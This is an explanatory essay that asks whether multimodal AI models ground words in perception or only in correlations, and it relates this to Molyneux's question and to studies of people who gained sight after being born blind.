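# Testing whether multimodal models ground words in perception or only in correlations

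## What does it mean to ground a word, and how do multimodal models link words to pictures?

To ground a word is to connect it to what it stands for through something other than more words, such as perception. A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of input, here mostly text and images, and can answer questions about a photograph in words. A correct answer does not show that the model's words are grounded. A model can produce "cube" because it detects the shape, because it detects a colour or background that usually appeared with cubes in its training pictures, or because the question alone made "cube" the likely word. Designing experiments that tell these cases apart is difficult.

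### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates the puzzle of how words connect to the world by asking readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Looking up one unknown word leads only to more unknown words, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. An adult who already speaks another language might still work out the meanings, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language. Adding the whole of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help, since it would only add more symbols.

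Harnad was criticizing the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. He argued that the symbols in such a system have meaning for the people who interpret them, but no meaning intrinsic to the system. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, so his argument does not apply directly to language models, which are neural networks. But a model trained only on text, like the dictionary's reader, receives only words.

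The proposed solution starts from two abilities, telling things apart and naming them. To tell one horse from another, a mind needs something like a copy of the shapes they cast on the retina. To call both of them "horse", it needs a detector for the features that horses share and that mules, donkeys and giraffes lack. Such a detector, which Harnad suggested neural networks could learn, links the name to horses causally, through light and the senses. A word can also be grounded through other grounded words, without direct experience of what it names. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" through the senses, and knows only that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one.

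Harnad considered grounding, strictly speaking, a problem for theories of the human mind and not for AI in general. If an ungrounded program does its job, its symbols don't need meaning of their own. But Harnad expected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

Researchers have since used "grounding" in wider and narrower senses. *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (Beinborn, Botschen and Gurevych, 2018) describes conceptual grounding as tying language to perceptual experience and bodily interaction with the environment. In computer vision, "grounding" often means only marking the region of an image that a phrase describes. Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, calls what image-and-text training provides a very narrow kind of grounding, because the model's only sense is vision and it does not explore anything.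 In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work on models measured correlations between visual and textual signals, while Harnad's definition requires a causal link.

### From pixels to the next word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical multimodal model into a vision encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them. Google's Gemma 3 is one example, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for it.

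The software cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 square patches. Each patch is 14 pixels on a side and starts out as 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The vision encoder, a network with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a new list of numbers that also reflects the other patches. The software then averages the lists of neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 lists called visual tokens.

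The language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers of a fixed length, so a projection converts the encoder's lists to that length. In the simplest version, the projection is a single matrix W that multiplies the encoder's output Z to give H = W · Z. The language model then processes the lists in H as if they were extra words placed near the question. Given these visual tokens, the question and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training lowers the correct word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word.

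Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an early open model of this kind, LLaVA, in two stages. They took an existing vision encoder and language model and first trained only the matrix connecting them, on 595,000 pictures with captions. The model got a picture and a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusted the matrix to make the original caption more probable. Next they updated the language model too, using 158,000 conversations, descriptions and pieces of reasoning about pictures. The encoder stayed fixed throughout. The source of those 158,000 examples matters for grounding, because a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them from captions and lists of object positions, without receiving the pictures.

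Most models in 2026 still begin with a pretrained encoder, but Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some models have no encoder and pass the patches almost directly to the language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained all of these designs on the same data with equal computing budgets. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder did worse on questions about pictures. In every case the training objective scored only the text, so learning about the picture improved a model's score only where it helped predict the words.

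Another kind of training teaches a model to match pictures to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the model CLIP this way on 400 million image-text pairs, without training it to predict the exact words of any caption. For a batch of N pictures and N captions, one network, the image encoder, turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network did the same for each caption. Training then raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP can therefore pick the best caption from a set but cannot write one. Models that do write often use an image encoder from CLIP or a close relative. LLaVA used CLIP's, and Gemma 3 uses SigLIP's.

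### Where the picture can enter, and where words can replace it

A word could become tied to a visual feature at any of several points along this path. If the encoder was trained partly on captions, its output may already group pictures roughly as words do. Wu and colleagues wanted visual tokens free of that influence, so they used DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. The projection can also align a visual pattern with the numbers the language model uses for a word. Inside the language model, attention lets each position in the sequence draw on the contents of other positions, so it can carry information from a visual token to the position where the model predicts the next word.

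The same path lets an answer come from words alone. Language models typically train on trillions of pieces of text, and from these they acquire strong expectations about which words follow which. The text prior is what the model expects the answer to be before any picture counts. A small identity separates it from the picture's share:

log p(answer | picture, question) = log p(answer | question) + log [ p(answer | picture, question) / p(answer | question) ]

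The first term on the right is the text prior, and the second is what the picture adds. Training raises their sum, regardless of which term increases. If the question alone gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, the surprisal is only about 0.15 bits, so the picture can reduce it by at most that much. At a probability of 0.5, the picture can reduce it by a full bit. Training on questions whose answers are easy to guess from the text therefore does little to make a model use the image.

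Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that when a model without an encoder was trained, its error on picture tasks fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Across the drop, the share of attention going to visual tokens at one middle layer rose from 0.217 to 0.645. They hypothesize that visual tokens get a learning signal only when text positions attend to them, and that text positions do not attend to them while they are uninformative. A pretrained encoder avoids the slow start because its output is useful from the beginning.

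The order of training seems to matter too. Brown and colleagues found that training on text alone for the first quarter to three quarters of the run lowered later scores on picture questions, even though the number of image-text examples stayed the same. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) likewise credits joint training on text and images with improving the model's abilities in both.

Even fully trained multimodal models can answer many questions about pictures from the text alone. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to a language model with 743 billion parameters. The combined model scored 56.8% on a hard multiple-choice exam about pictures and 42.3% when the pictures were left out. Random guessing would score 12.2%.

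### Red cubes and blue spheres

An invented example shows why a good score with the pictures present is not enough to show grounding. Suppose each training picture contains one object, either a red cube (70% of pictures) or a blue sphere (30%), and the question is always "What is this?" Three separate training runs produce a model that answers by shape, a model that answers by colour, and a model that ignores the picture and always outputs "cube", the more common word.

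| Answer depends on | Red cube | Blue sphere | Blue cube | Red sphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | cube | sphere | cube | sphere |
| Colour | cube | sphere | sphere | cube |
| Text prior only | cube | cube | cube | cube |

Ordinary test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they contain only red cubes and blue spheres. The shape model and the colour model both get every one right, so more such pictures would not distinguish them. The training score cannot distinguish them either, because if both models give the correct word a probability of 1, both have a surprisal of zero. The test pictures do distinguish both from the model that always outputs "cube", which is right only 70% of the time.

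Given a blue cube, the shape model outputs "cube" and the colour model outputs "sphere". But the model that relies on the text prior also outputs "cube", so a correct answer for the blue cube alone is weak evidence that a model used shape. The tester also needs to try the red sphere. A real model may weigh both shape and colour, and might give the two words similar probabilities for a blue cube. In that case, the probabilities are more informative than the single word it outputs.

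One could object to calling the colour model wrong, because a learner who had only these pictures could just as well take "cube" to be the word for red things. That is a mistake because of how English speakers use the word, which the pictures do not show. A multimodal model has somewhat more to go on than this learner, because its language part has trained on sentences about cubes having faces and corners.

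A network will not necessarily learn the shape. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports on image classifiers trained on data in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. Colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the trained network's internal activity. Shape was much harder to recover, and at some layers it was harder to recover than from an untrained network. Current multimodal models are newer and far larger, so they may not share the preference for colour, but they too may learn two features unequally well even when both predict the label equally well.

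The remedy is a test set that breaks the link. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) describes one made from handwritten digits. During training, red goes with 1 and green with 5, but in the test the colours no longer match the digits.

Unlike the invented data, pictures from the web include plenty of blue cubes, so the problem there is one of degree. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures co-occurrence in the training data by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two concepts appear together than they would if they were independent. In the invented data, red and cube score log(0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7)), about 0.36 with natural logarithms, while blue and cube score minus infinity because they never appear together. For real concepts,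 CLIP's accuracy correlated closely with this measure, and the correlation persisted in larger models built on CLIP. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) also identifies 124 distinct misleading regularities in everyday questions about pictures.

As Trott explains, a model can also match captions to pictures well while ignoring where things are, because a training batch will rarely hold two captions that differ only in a preposition, such as "dog under table" and "dog on table". On a test with such captions, the best of several small models chose correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 25% for chance and 100% for people.

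### Three questions about one word

When a model outputs "cube" for a picture of a cube, one can ask:

1. Does the answer depend on the picture?
2. Does it depend on the right feature of the picture?
3. Does the word refer to the object?

A tester can expose the model that always outputs "cube" by removing the picture or swapping it for another, since the model's answer stays the same. The colour model would pass that check. To detect it, the tester has to intervene, which means changing one thing in the input or inside the model to find out what causes the answer. Here the tester repaints the cube, keeps its shape, and checks whether the word changes.

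Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. Even for the shape model, it is unclear what "cube" refers to. The model receives a pattern of pixels, and the same pattern could come from a wooden block, a drawing of one, or a flat hexagon painted to look solid. Testing it on repainted cubes therefore cannot show whether "cube" stands for the block or for the pattern. Harnad held that a name a system reliably produces in the presence of horses is only a label, part of "an inert taxonomy", until the system can combine it with other names into statements. Other theories base reference on facts outside the speaker, such as the word's history in a community. Under such a theory, a model's word "cube" might refer to cubes even if the model misnamed every blue one.

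## What does Molyneux's question ask, and what would each answer show?

Someone who has often seen cubes and heard people call them cubes may simply have learned to pair the word with the look. To test whether understanding "cube" involves more than that pairing, we would want a person who understands the word but has never seen anything. In 1688 the Irish scientist and politician William Molyneux described such a person in a letter to the philosopher John Locke.

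### Two letters to Locke

Molyneux worked on optics, and his wife had gone blind in the first year of their marriage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Problem*, a French extract from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* prompted the letter. Locke distinguished ideas that come from one sense, such as colour, from ideas that come from several, such as shape and movement. He held that a person who lacks a sense also lacks the ideas that come only from it, so a blind person has no idea of colour. Shape is less clear, because a blind person gets an idea of it from touch.

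In the letter, which Locke never answered, Molyneux imagined a man born blind who has handled a globe and a cube of about the same size and learned which is which. The man then gains his sight, with the two objects on a table in front of him. Molyneux asked whether the man could, before touching them, "know which is the Globe and which the Cube". He also asked whether the man could know by sight that objects 20 or 1,000 feet away were out of reach.

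Molyneux sent Locke a revised question in March 1693, after some years of friendly correspondence. He dropped the part about distance and made the two objects the same metal as well as nearly the same size, so that little except their shape would differ to the touch. The man now had to "distinguish, and tell" which was which, rather than know it. Locke printed this version in the second edition of the *Essay* in 1694, along with Molyneux's own answer, which was no.

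Matthen and Cohen (2024), in *Molyneux’s question about perceptual knowledge*, suggest that Molyneux dropped "know" from his 1688 wording because it seemed to make the test harder for no reason. A man who cannot pick out the cube certainly does not know which object it is. But they argue that the word changes the question. Something that looks like a sphere from one side may be an ellipsoid, and to rule that out one has to look from other angles or turn it over. The blind man has ways of checking a shape by touch. The 1688 wording raises the question of whether he would also have ways of checking it by sight, while a man could pass the 1693 test at a glance without having any.

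Locke agreed with Molyneux's answer, but said only that the man could not tell "at first sight" and "with certainty". These qualifications make a "no" easier to defend, because a man who got it right hesitantly, or after ten minutes of looking, would not count against Locke.

### Why Molyneux, Locke and Berkeley answered no

Molyneux reasoned that the man knows from experience how a cube's corner presses unevenly on his hand, but not how it looks. The man has yet to learn the link between the two.

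Locke's reason is harder to make out, because he thought both sight and touch give us ideas of shape, which seems to favour a "yes". Matthen and Cohen reconstruct his reason from his account of general ideas. When you hold a cube, you feel its temperature, texture and size as well as its shape, and you form the general idea of a cube by subtracting everything irrelevant. But Locke took each experience to belong to a single sense, so what remains is still an idea of touch. Sight yields a separate idea in the same way. Both ideas fit the geometrical definition of a cube, and only experience teaches us that they go together. Matthen and Cohen call this inference dubious, and I think they are right in at least one respect. An experience of touch can contain elements that are not peculiar to touch, such as the number of corners, and the subtraction might leave only those.

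The man might also fail because he has not learned to see depth, whatever the relation between sight and touch. Locke placed the question in a passage about how judgement changes what we see. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Question* explains, Locke thought that a globe first looks like a flat circle of varied colours, and that only practice makes it look like a ball of one colour. In 1749 the French philosopher Denis Diderot proposed replacing the solids with a square and a circle, which removes this difficulty. Many later versions also use flat shapes.

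George Berkeley's "no", published in 1709, was more radical. He held that the ideas of sight and touch have nothing in common, so a seen line and a felt line cannot be added together to make a longer one. He also held that sight on its own does not present space. In his view, we learn from experience which colours and lights go with which feelings and movements, and he compared this link to the one between a word and its meaning. The newly sighted man looking at a cube would then be like someone hearing a foreign word for a thing he knows well.

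An obvious objection is that a seen square has four corners, like a felt one, while a circle has none. Levin (2008), in *Molyneux’s Question and the Individuation of Perceptual Concepts*, discusses Berkeley's reply that the parts may match in number but differ in kind. Berkeley still allowed that a visible square is better suited than a visible circle to represent a felt square. This is a substantial concession, because if the man can count corners by sight as well as by touch, he has something to reason from.

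### Leibniz's conditional yes

Gottfried Leibniz, writing in 1704, thought that the man could work it out, because a globe has no points that stand out from the rest of its surface and a cube has eight. Leibniz wanted the man to have time to get used to seeing. He also required the man to know that the two things in front of him were the cube and the globe, so that the man only had to decide which was which.

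Leibniz accepted that, without that information, the man might see both objects and not think of the shapes he knew by touch. He remarked that Molyneux and Locke were perhaps closer to his opinion than they seemed. Both Locke and Leibniz could be right, since Locke denied that the man could succeed instantly, with certainty and without help, while Leibniz said he could succeed eventually and with help.

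The task is much easier because the man only has to choose between a cube, which has eight corners, and a sphere, which has none. Noticing any corner is enough. If the objects were a cube and a brick, both would have eight corners, twelve edges and six faces, and he would have to compare lengths by eye. Levin gives a flat example, a figure with four equal sides that curve inwards. A man who reasoned from the number of sides and corners might well call it a square.

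### Evans's square of lights

The philosopher Gareth Evans tried to identify the disagreement beneath these answers in an essay published posthumously in 1985 (reprinted in Noë and Thompson 2002, *Vision and Mind*). He thought most of the medical cases cited for "no" were irrelevant, because the patients experienced a confusing succession of light and colour and did not see shapes at all. Evans instead imagined doctors bypassing the man's eyes and stimulating his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, so that he experiences four points of light arranged in a square. The question is then whether the man would call the arrangement a square.

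Evans presented the argument through two imaginary philosophers, B and V. V holds that there is only one concept of a square and that the blind man already has it, so he should be ready to apply the word to the four lights, which are another instance of it, without a hint. B, who follows Berkeley, holds that the man's concept covers only squares he can feel, and that he needs another for squares he can see.

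V's position draws on an account of what perceiving a location involves. Hearing a sound as coming from the right partly consists in being ready to turn or reach to the right, without first working out which way that is. Evans argued that words like "right" and "up" get their meaning from such connections with action. Someone feeling a square finds one corner to the right, another below it, and so on. If sight also places things in relation to what the body can do, the man would see the four lights in the same arrangement. B can deny that the lights would seem to the man to be anywhere in relation to his body.

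If the man saw the arrangement clearly and still could not name it, V would be wrong. But if he named it correctly, B would not have to concede, because an inborn link in the brain from seen squares to felt ones might let the man answer correctly while having two concepts. Evans concluded that Molyneux's experiment could not decide between B and V. He also denied that their dispute was about innate ideas, since the man could have learned V's single concept by handling squares, while B's link could be innate.

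### Could the man doubt that the shapes are the same?

Suppose that the lights remind the man of how a square feels, and he says "square". He is right, but he might reasonably wonder whether the lights have the shape he knows by touch or only remind him of it. Nobody has this doubt about two squares seen side by side in good light. The philosopher E. J. Green (2024) describes sight and touch as rationally connected if a person could not reasonably have this doubt after attending to the shapes, reflecting for long enough and making no mistake in reasoning.

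Green separates two questions. The first is whether this connection holds in ordinary sighted people, between the states of mind they actually use when they recognise by eye something they have felt. The second is whether it must hold in any possible being that perceives shape through both senses. Newly sighted people are poor evidence on the first question, because their vision may represent shapes differently from that of ordinary sighted people. They could still supply a counterexample to the claim about every possible being, but it would have to be someone who clearly saw a square, clearly felt one, and could still rationally doubt that the shapes were the same.

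John Campbell's theory of perception seems to exclude such a person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that the shape of the object itself gives the experience its character, so seeing a square and feeling one must be alike in that respect. Green replies that two senses can present the same shape in different terms. One sense might register the distance from the centre to the edge in each direction. For a square with sides of 2 cm, that distance ranges from 1 cm at the middle of a side to about 1.41 cm at a corner. The other sense might register four straight edges of equal length and four right angles. Both descriptions fit the same figure, but a person could have both experiences without the concepts needed to prove it.

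### Does the answer have to come at once?

Berkeley required the man to identify the shapes as soon as he saw them. Levin says this could mean that the answer must be immediate in time, so that it comes straight away, or immediate in knowledge, so that the man recognises the shape without inferring what it is or relying on an association. Levin suggests that Berkeley cared about speed only as a sign of immediate knowledge, since a man who takes his time might be counting corners.

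If so, a tester can remove opportunities for inference and then let the man look as long as he likes. Levin's controls include not telling him which shapes to expect and not letting him both see and touch other shapes beforehand. The tester can also pair the square with a figure that closely resembles it, or use single lines and arcs.

Levin argues, against Evans, that success under these conditions would be enough to show a single concept. Levin means a purely recognitional concept, which is a disposition to class new things as "another one of those". If that disposition carries over from touch to sight, a shared concept requires nothing more.

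Levin considers a case that challenges this view. A man who knows heat by touch gains sight and recognises glowing coals as hot because of an inborn link. It seems odd to say that he has one concept of heat for both senses. Levin answers that if the man could also tell by sight which of two coals was hotter, his concept of heat would be as good a candidate for a shared concept as a concept of shape. This is consistent, but it means that any inborn link counts as a shared concept if it is systematic enough. Levin's definition of a concept therefore removes Evans's distinction, which anyone who thinks that concepts must also supply reasons will want to keep.

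Giving the man more time creates another problem. In *Molyneux's Enduring Question with Janet Levin and Brian Glenney*, an episode of the podcast Love & Philosophy, Glenney argues that touch must train sight. By the time the man sees well enough for a fair test, he may have already learned the link between sight and touch, and the test was meant to rule out such learning. Levin questions whether this training is necessary. Matthen and Cohen propose a way to tell development from learning. If the ability appears on a fixed timetable, the visual system probably needed time to start working properly. If it depends on how much experience the person has had, that suggests learning.

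### Why a common code is not enough

Altieri (2015), in *Multimodal theories of recognition and their relation to Molyneux's question*, argues that a "yes" requires more than an innate idea of a sphere. It also requires a further assumption, such as a common code, meaning that the brain represents objects in the same form whichever sense the information came from, or automatically translates it into that form. Altieri points out that most people with normal hearing know what a sphere is, but without practice they probably could not tell one from another object by the way sound reverberates off it.

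*Is Molyneux's question really about multisensory integration?* (2025) argues that even a common code would not be enough, because the senses must also be connected. The man's visual system might represent a square exactly as touch does, but have no route from the new representation to the stored one that he associates with the word "square". He would then fail the test, and a tester could not tell from the failure alone whether he lacked this connection or whether, as Berkeley held, the two senses share nothing.

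The 2025 paper also holds, less convincingly, that a "yes" requires the common code in addition to the connections. Levin cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who points out that people might be born with rules that convert the representations of one sense directly into those of another. With such rules, the man could name the square even if sight and touch used different codes.

### What each result would leave open

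Except where a row mentions a hint, the man does not know which shapes to expect.

| Result | Explanations still possible | Further test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He cannot tell the shapes apart by sight | His eyes are at fault, or the visual parts of his brain are | Stimulate the visual cortex directly and ask whether he now sees distinct shapes |
| He can tell them apart but cannot name them | Sight and touch share nothing, or they share a code but lack a connection | Teach him the link for squares only, then see whether he can name a triangle |
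| He can name a square and a circle, but not a cube and a globe | He cannot yet see depth, or he sees solids well but cannot link them to touch | Ask him to match solids by sight alone, from different angles |
| He names them only after a hint about which two to expect | He is reasoning from features such as corners, or he recognises the shapes but is too unsure to say so | Keep the hint, but replace the circle with a four-cornered figure whose sides curve inwards |
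| He names them only after several days | His sight has matured, or he has learned the link by handling things he sees | Compare people tested after the same number of days who have handled different amounts of what they see |
| He names them at once, and also tells squares from near-squares | He has one concept for both senses, or two with an inborn link | Ask whether, after reflection, he can reasonably doubt that the seen and felt shapes are the same (on Levin's view, there is no difference left to find) |

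## What happened when people born blind gained sight?

Some people who are blind from birth later gain sight, usually when a surgeon removes cataracts, which cloud the eye's lens. Researchers have tried versions of Molyneux's test on such patients, but suitable ones are rare. Patients must be old enough to follow instructions, and anyone who could see during the first year or two of life may have learned then to match how things look with how they feel. Doctors in rich countries find and treat most curable blindness in infancy, so much of the recent work has taken place in India and Ethiopia.

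### Cheselden's patient, S.B. and M.M.

In 1728 the English surgeon William Cheselden described a patient, blind from birth, who could not tell objects apart by sight after his operation. Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia, in *Molyneux’s Question and the Semantics of Seeing*, add that the patient thought everything he saw was touching his eyes. The case is open to Evans's objection that such patients may not see shapes at all.

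Two later patients saw much better. S.B. lost his sight as a toddler and regained it at 52. He could name almost everything in his hospital room, read the time on a wall clock and recognise capital letters he had learned by touch. But he expected a quarter moon to look like a slice of cake, and was surprised to see a crescent. M.M. lost his sight at three and regained it at 43. Two years later he felt he was still guessing at what he saw, though he had become better at it.

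S.B.'s recognition of letters looks like cross-modal transfer, which means recognizing through one sense something learned only through another. He is unlikely to have known the alphabet as a toddler. But he may have learned in infancy how a felt edge or corner looks, which would have helped him work out the letters decades later.

### Matching a felt shape to a seen one

In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published the best-known test of patients blind from birth. They found five patients, aged 8 to 17, through Project Prakash, which treats children in India for curable blindness and studies how their vision develops. Four had dense cataracts in both eyes, and the fifth had clouded corneas. Before treatment, all five could tell light from dark, and two could also tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes.

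The researchers tested each patient within 48 hours of treatment to the first eye. The patient felt or saw a sample object, then felt or saw two objects and had to pick out the sample, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The objects came from 20 pairs of toy building blocks. Each pair appeared only once in each condition, so patients couldn't learn the answer for a particular pair.

| Sample and choice | Average score | What the score helps rule out |
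| --- | --- | --- |
| Touch, then touch | 98% | The patients misunderstood the task, forgot the sample or could not feel the difference |
| Vision, then vision | 92% | The patients' sight was too poor to tell the objects apart |
| Touch, then vision | 58% | Easy transfer from touch to sight |

The first two conditions are within-modality controls, which check that the subject can do the task using each sense alone. Cheselden's patient would have failed the second control.

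The team also tried to make the objects easy to see. From 30 cm away, they covered between 6 and 20 degrees of the visual field, so they were roughly 3 to 11 cm across. The patient with the weakest sight could resolve details of about half a degree, and even the smallest object was about eleven times that size. The background was plain white, so the patients did not have to separate the object from its surroundings.

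The order of the tasks was a weakness in the procedure. According to Brogaard and colleagues, the patients did the touch-to-touch task first, then touch-to-vision, then vision-to-vision. This gave them some practice at looking at the blocks before the visual control. The practice probably had only a small effect, but mixing the conditions together would have removed it.

The researchers were able to retest three patients on touch-to-vision matching, using new objects of a similar kind and giving no training in between. All three now scored well above chance. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* (Cheng, 2015) puts their average at about 80%. One patient was retested after five days, another after a week, and the third after about four and a half months, although Cheng gives the interval as five days.

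Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question was "likely negative". They also thought the rapid improvement meant that the brain's machinery for linking the senses might already be in place before experience sets it. They suggested that a learned link could be useful because a child's hands grow and a baby's eyesight sharpens, so a fixed link between touch and sight would soon be out of date.

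### How much can 20 trials show?

Suppose a patient completes all 20 trials by guessing. The probability of getting at least 15 right is

P(X ≥ 15) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right. A two-tailed test also counts equally extreme low scores, which doubles the figure to about 0.041. That is just under the usual 5% limit. For 14 correct answers the two-tailed figure is 0.115, so 15 is the lowest score that counts as better than guessing.

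Now suppose the patient has a little transfer. She recognises the felt object by sight in 30% of trials and guesses in the others, which gives a true accuracy of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. She will reach 15 correct answers only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise her result will look like guessing.

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance of success if true accuracy is 65% | Chance of success if true accuracy is 80% |
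| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 25% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 51% | over 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 83% | over 99% |

None of the five patients differed significantly from chance on the transfer task. Even if each had a true accuracy of 65%, there would be about a one in four chance that none of them would. Pooling their answers makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but the result is still not significant. Assuming 20 trials each, they answered 58 out of 100 correctly and needed 61 for significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes both guessing and modest transfer.

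The difference between the conditions is much better supported. The patients matched seen objects to other seen objects far better than they matched felt objects to seen ones, and the difference was statistically significant even with so few patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the patients were worse at transferring shapes from touch to sight than at comparing them by sight, but weak evidence that they could not transfer them at all.

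### Did the patients see shapes, or only features?

The philosopher John Schwenkler argued in 2012 and 2013 that the visual control was too easy. The patients viewed the blocks from a single angle, so they could have matched two of them by colour, shadow or rough outline without seeing either one's three-dimensional shape. By touch, they could also feel the sides and back. If the patients could not yet see three-dimensional shape, they had nothing suitable to compare with what they had felt. They would then have failed because of their vision, as Cheselden's patient did, and the control would not have detected the problem.

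Held and colleagues had considered a similar explanation in their original paper. They doubted that three-dimensional vision could have improved enough within days to explain the better scores, because other work had suggested that newly sighted people take many months to learn to divide a scene into objects. They thought it more likely that the patients relied on flat features that both sight and touch can detect, such as corners, edges and curved segments. If so, the patients could probably already see the features they needed at the first test but had not yet learned to match them to the features they felt. The team left open whether patients who had three-dimensional vision from the start would have succeeded immediately.

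This reply is reasonable but leaves a gap. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* (Clarke, 2016) restates Schwenkler's point that a patient may see edges and colours without seeing them as parts of one bounded object. It would be hard for such a patient to compare the corners they see with a block in the hand. A few days of looking might be enough to start grouping these features into objects, even if full three-dimensional vision takes much longer.

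Other studies support the suspicion that newly sighted people see less than their scores on simple tasks suggest. Ayelet McKyton and colleagues tested people who had cataract surgery after the age of five and found that they had trouble seeing illusory contours, the edges most people see where separate fragments line up. Gupta, Narang and colleagues (2026) report in *Compromised symmetry perception following prolonged visual deprivation* that symmetry perception is also impaired.

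Schwenkler proposed two changes to the experiment. One was to let the objects or the patients move, since motion helps to reveal solid shape. Some evidence supports this. M.M. identified solid shapes perfectly when the display simulated motion, though M.M. had had three years of normal sight as a child. Project Prakash patients did better at naming pictures of things that people often see moving. Kevin Connolly, another philosopher, doubted that patients could use depth cues so soon after surgery. Cheng adds that motion is only one of at least 13 such cues and sees no clear reason to single it out.

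The other proposal was to use simpler shapes, or flat ones like Diderot's square and circle. Connolly supported this and suggested raised-line drawings, which blind people read with their fingers. But Cheng argues that using raised lines moves the difficulty from sight to touch, because blind people find it hard to connect a raised outline with the solid objects they handle. Most blind children make many mistakes even with simple outlines, and many are unsure whether a shape's contour has to be continuous. Cheng thinks more training before surgery could solve this. A touch-to-touch control would show whether the training had worked.

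Clarke objects that simpler shapes make the test easier to pass by counting corners, as Leibniz's man could. Patients could also have used reasoning to match the toy blocks, by counting the studs on top or pairing a block that has many edges with the busier-looking object. Mirror-image blocks would not fully prevent this, because a patient could notice that one has more edges on the left. Making the objects easier to see may also make them easier to match by reasoning. Clarke suggests using speed, among other signs, to tell perception from inference.

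### Later patients

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, studied one child who began to match shapes between sight and touch within two days of surgery. They took this to mean that the link between the two senses is prearranged. But the child had explored the objects by sight and touch together, which gave the child a chance to learn the pairing, and Molyneux's question excludes such learning. The case therefore shows how quickly a child can learn the link, but not whether the child could have matched the shapes without learning.

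*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) reported much higher scores than Held's patients achieved at first. The children were treated in Ethiopia through the Himalayan Cataract Project. Each child felt a wooden shape inside an opaque bag and pointed to the matching one of two visible shapes, which were either solid objects or flat pictures on a screen. Two boys with cataracts in both eyes from birth each got 9 out of 10 right, four and five days after surgery. Guessing would produce a score that extreme, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

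Maimon and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of inborn connections that sight had uncovered. The result fits Held's retests equally well, since several days had passed. But it is evidence against the idea that patients need full depth vision before they can match shapes, because both boys failed a test of binocular depth perception. They also seem to have had little trouble matching a solid in the hand to a flat picture.

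There are reasons for caution about these boys. Some of the information about their early blindness came from their parents, and one boy's better eye tested at 6/6 after surgery, which is normal vision. Children treated late for dense cataracts usually see much less well. A third boy, who was born with a cataract in only one eye, scored just 6 out of 10. This is puzzling because his other eye also tested at 6/6, and a child who has always had one good eye should find the task easy. Maimon and colleagues do not report whether he used only the treated eye, and they describe no touch-to-touch or vision-to-vision control that could explain his score.

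In *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021) tested how patients combine touch and sight once they have both. Sixteen patients judged the height of a 2 cm object while touching it and looking at it through a lens that made it appear 3.5 cm high. A patient who relied only on touch would judge it to be about 2 cm high, and one who relied only on sight about 3.5 cm. The patients gave vision an average weight of 0.34. If each sense on its own gave an accurate reading, their combined estimate would be about 2 + 0.34 × 1.5 = 2.5 cm.

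Sighted controls relied more on vision, even when the researchers blurred their sight to match the patients'. Seven patients took the test shortly after surgery and again about four months later. By the second test, their weighting was indistinguishable from the controls'.

A second experiment measured whether having both senses made the judgements more precise. In theory, a person who combines them in the best way should have an error variance of

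σ²(both) = σ²(vision) × σ²(touch) / [σ²(vision) + σ²(touch)]

If each sense alone had a typical error of 6 mm, the best possible combination of the two would have an error of about 4.2 mm. Twenty-three patients were, on average, no more precise with both senses than with the better one alone. Five of them returned for further tests. They fell short of the theoretical best two days after surgery but matched it from about four months onwards. Neither experiment tests transfer, since the patients saw and felt the same object at the same time. But the results suggest that making full use of the link between sight and touch takes longer than forming it.

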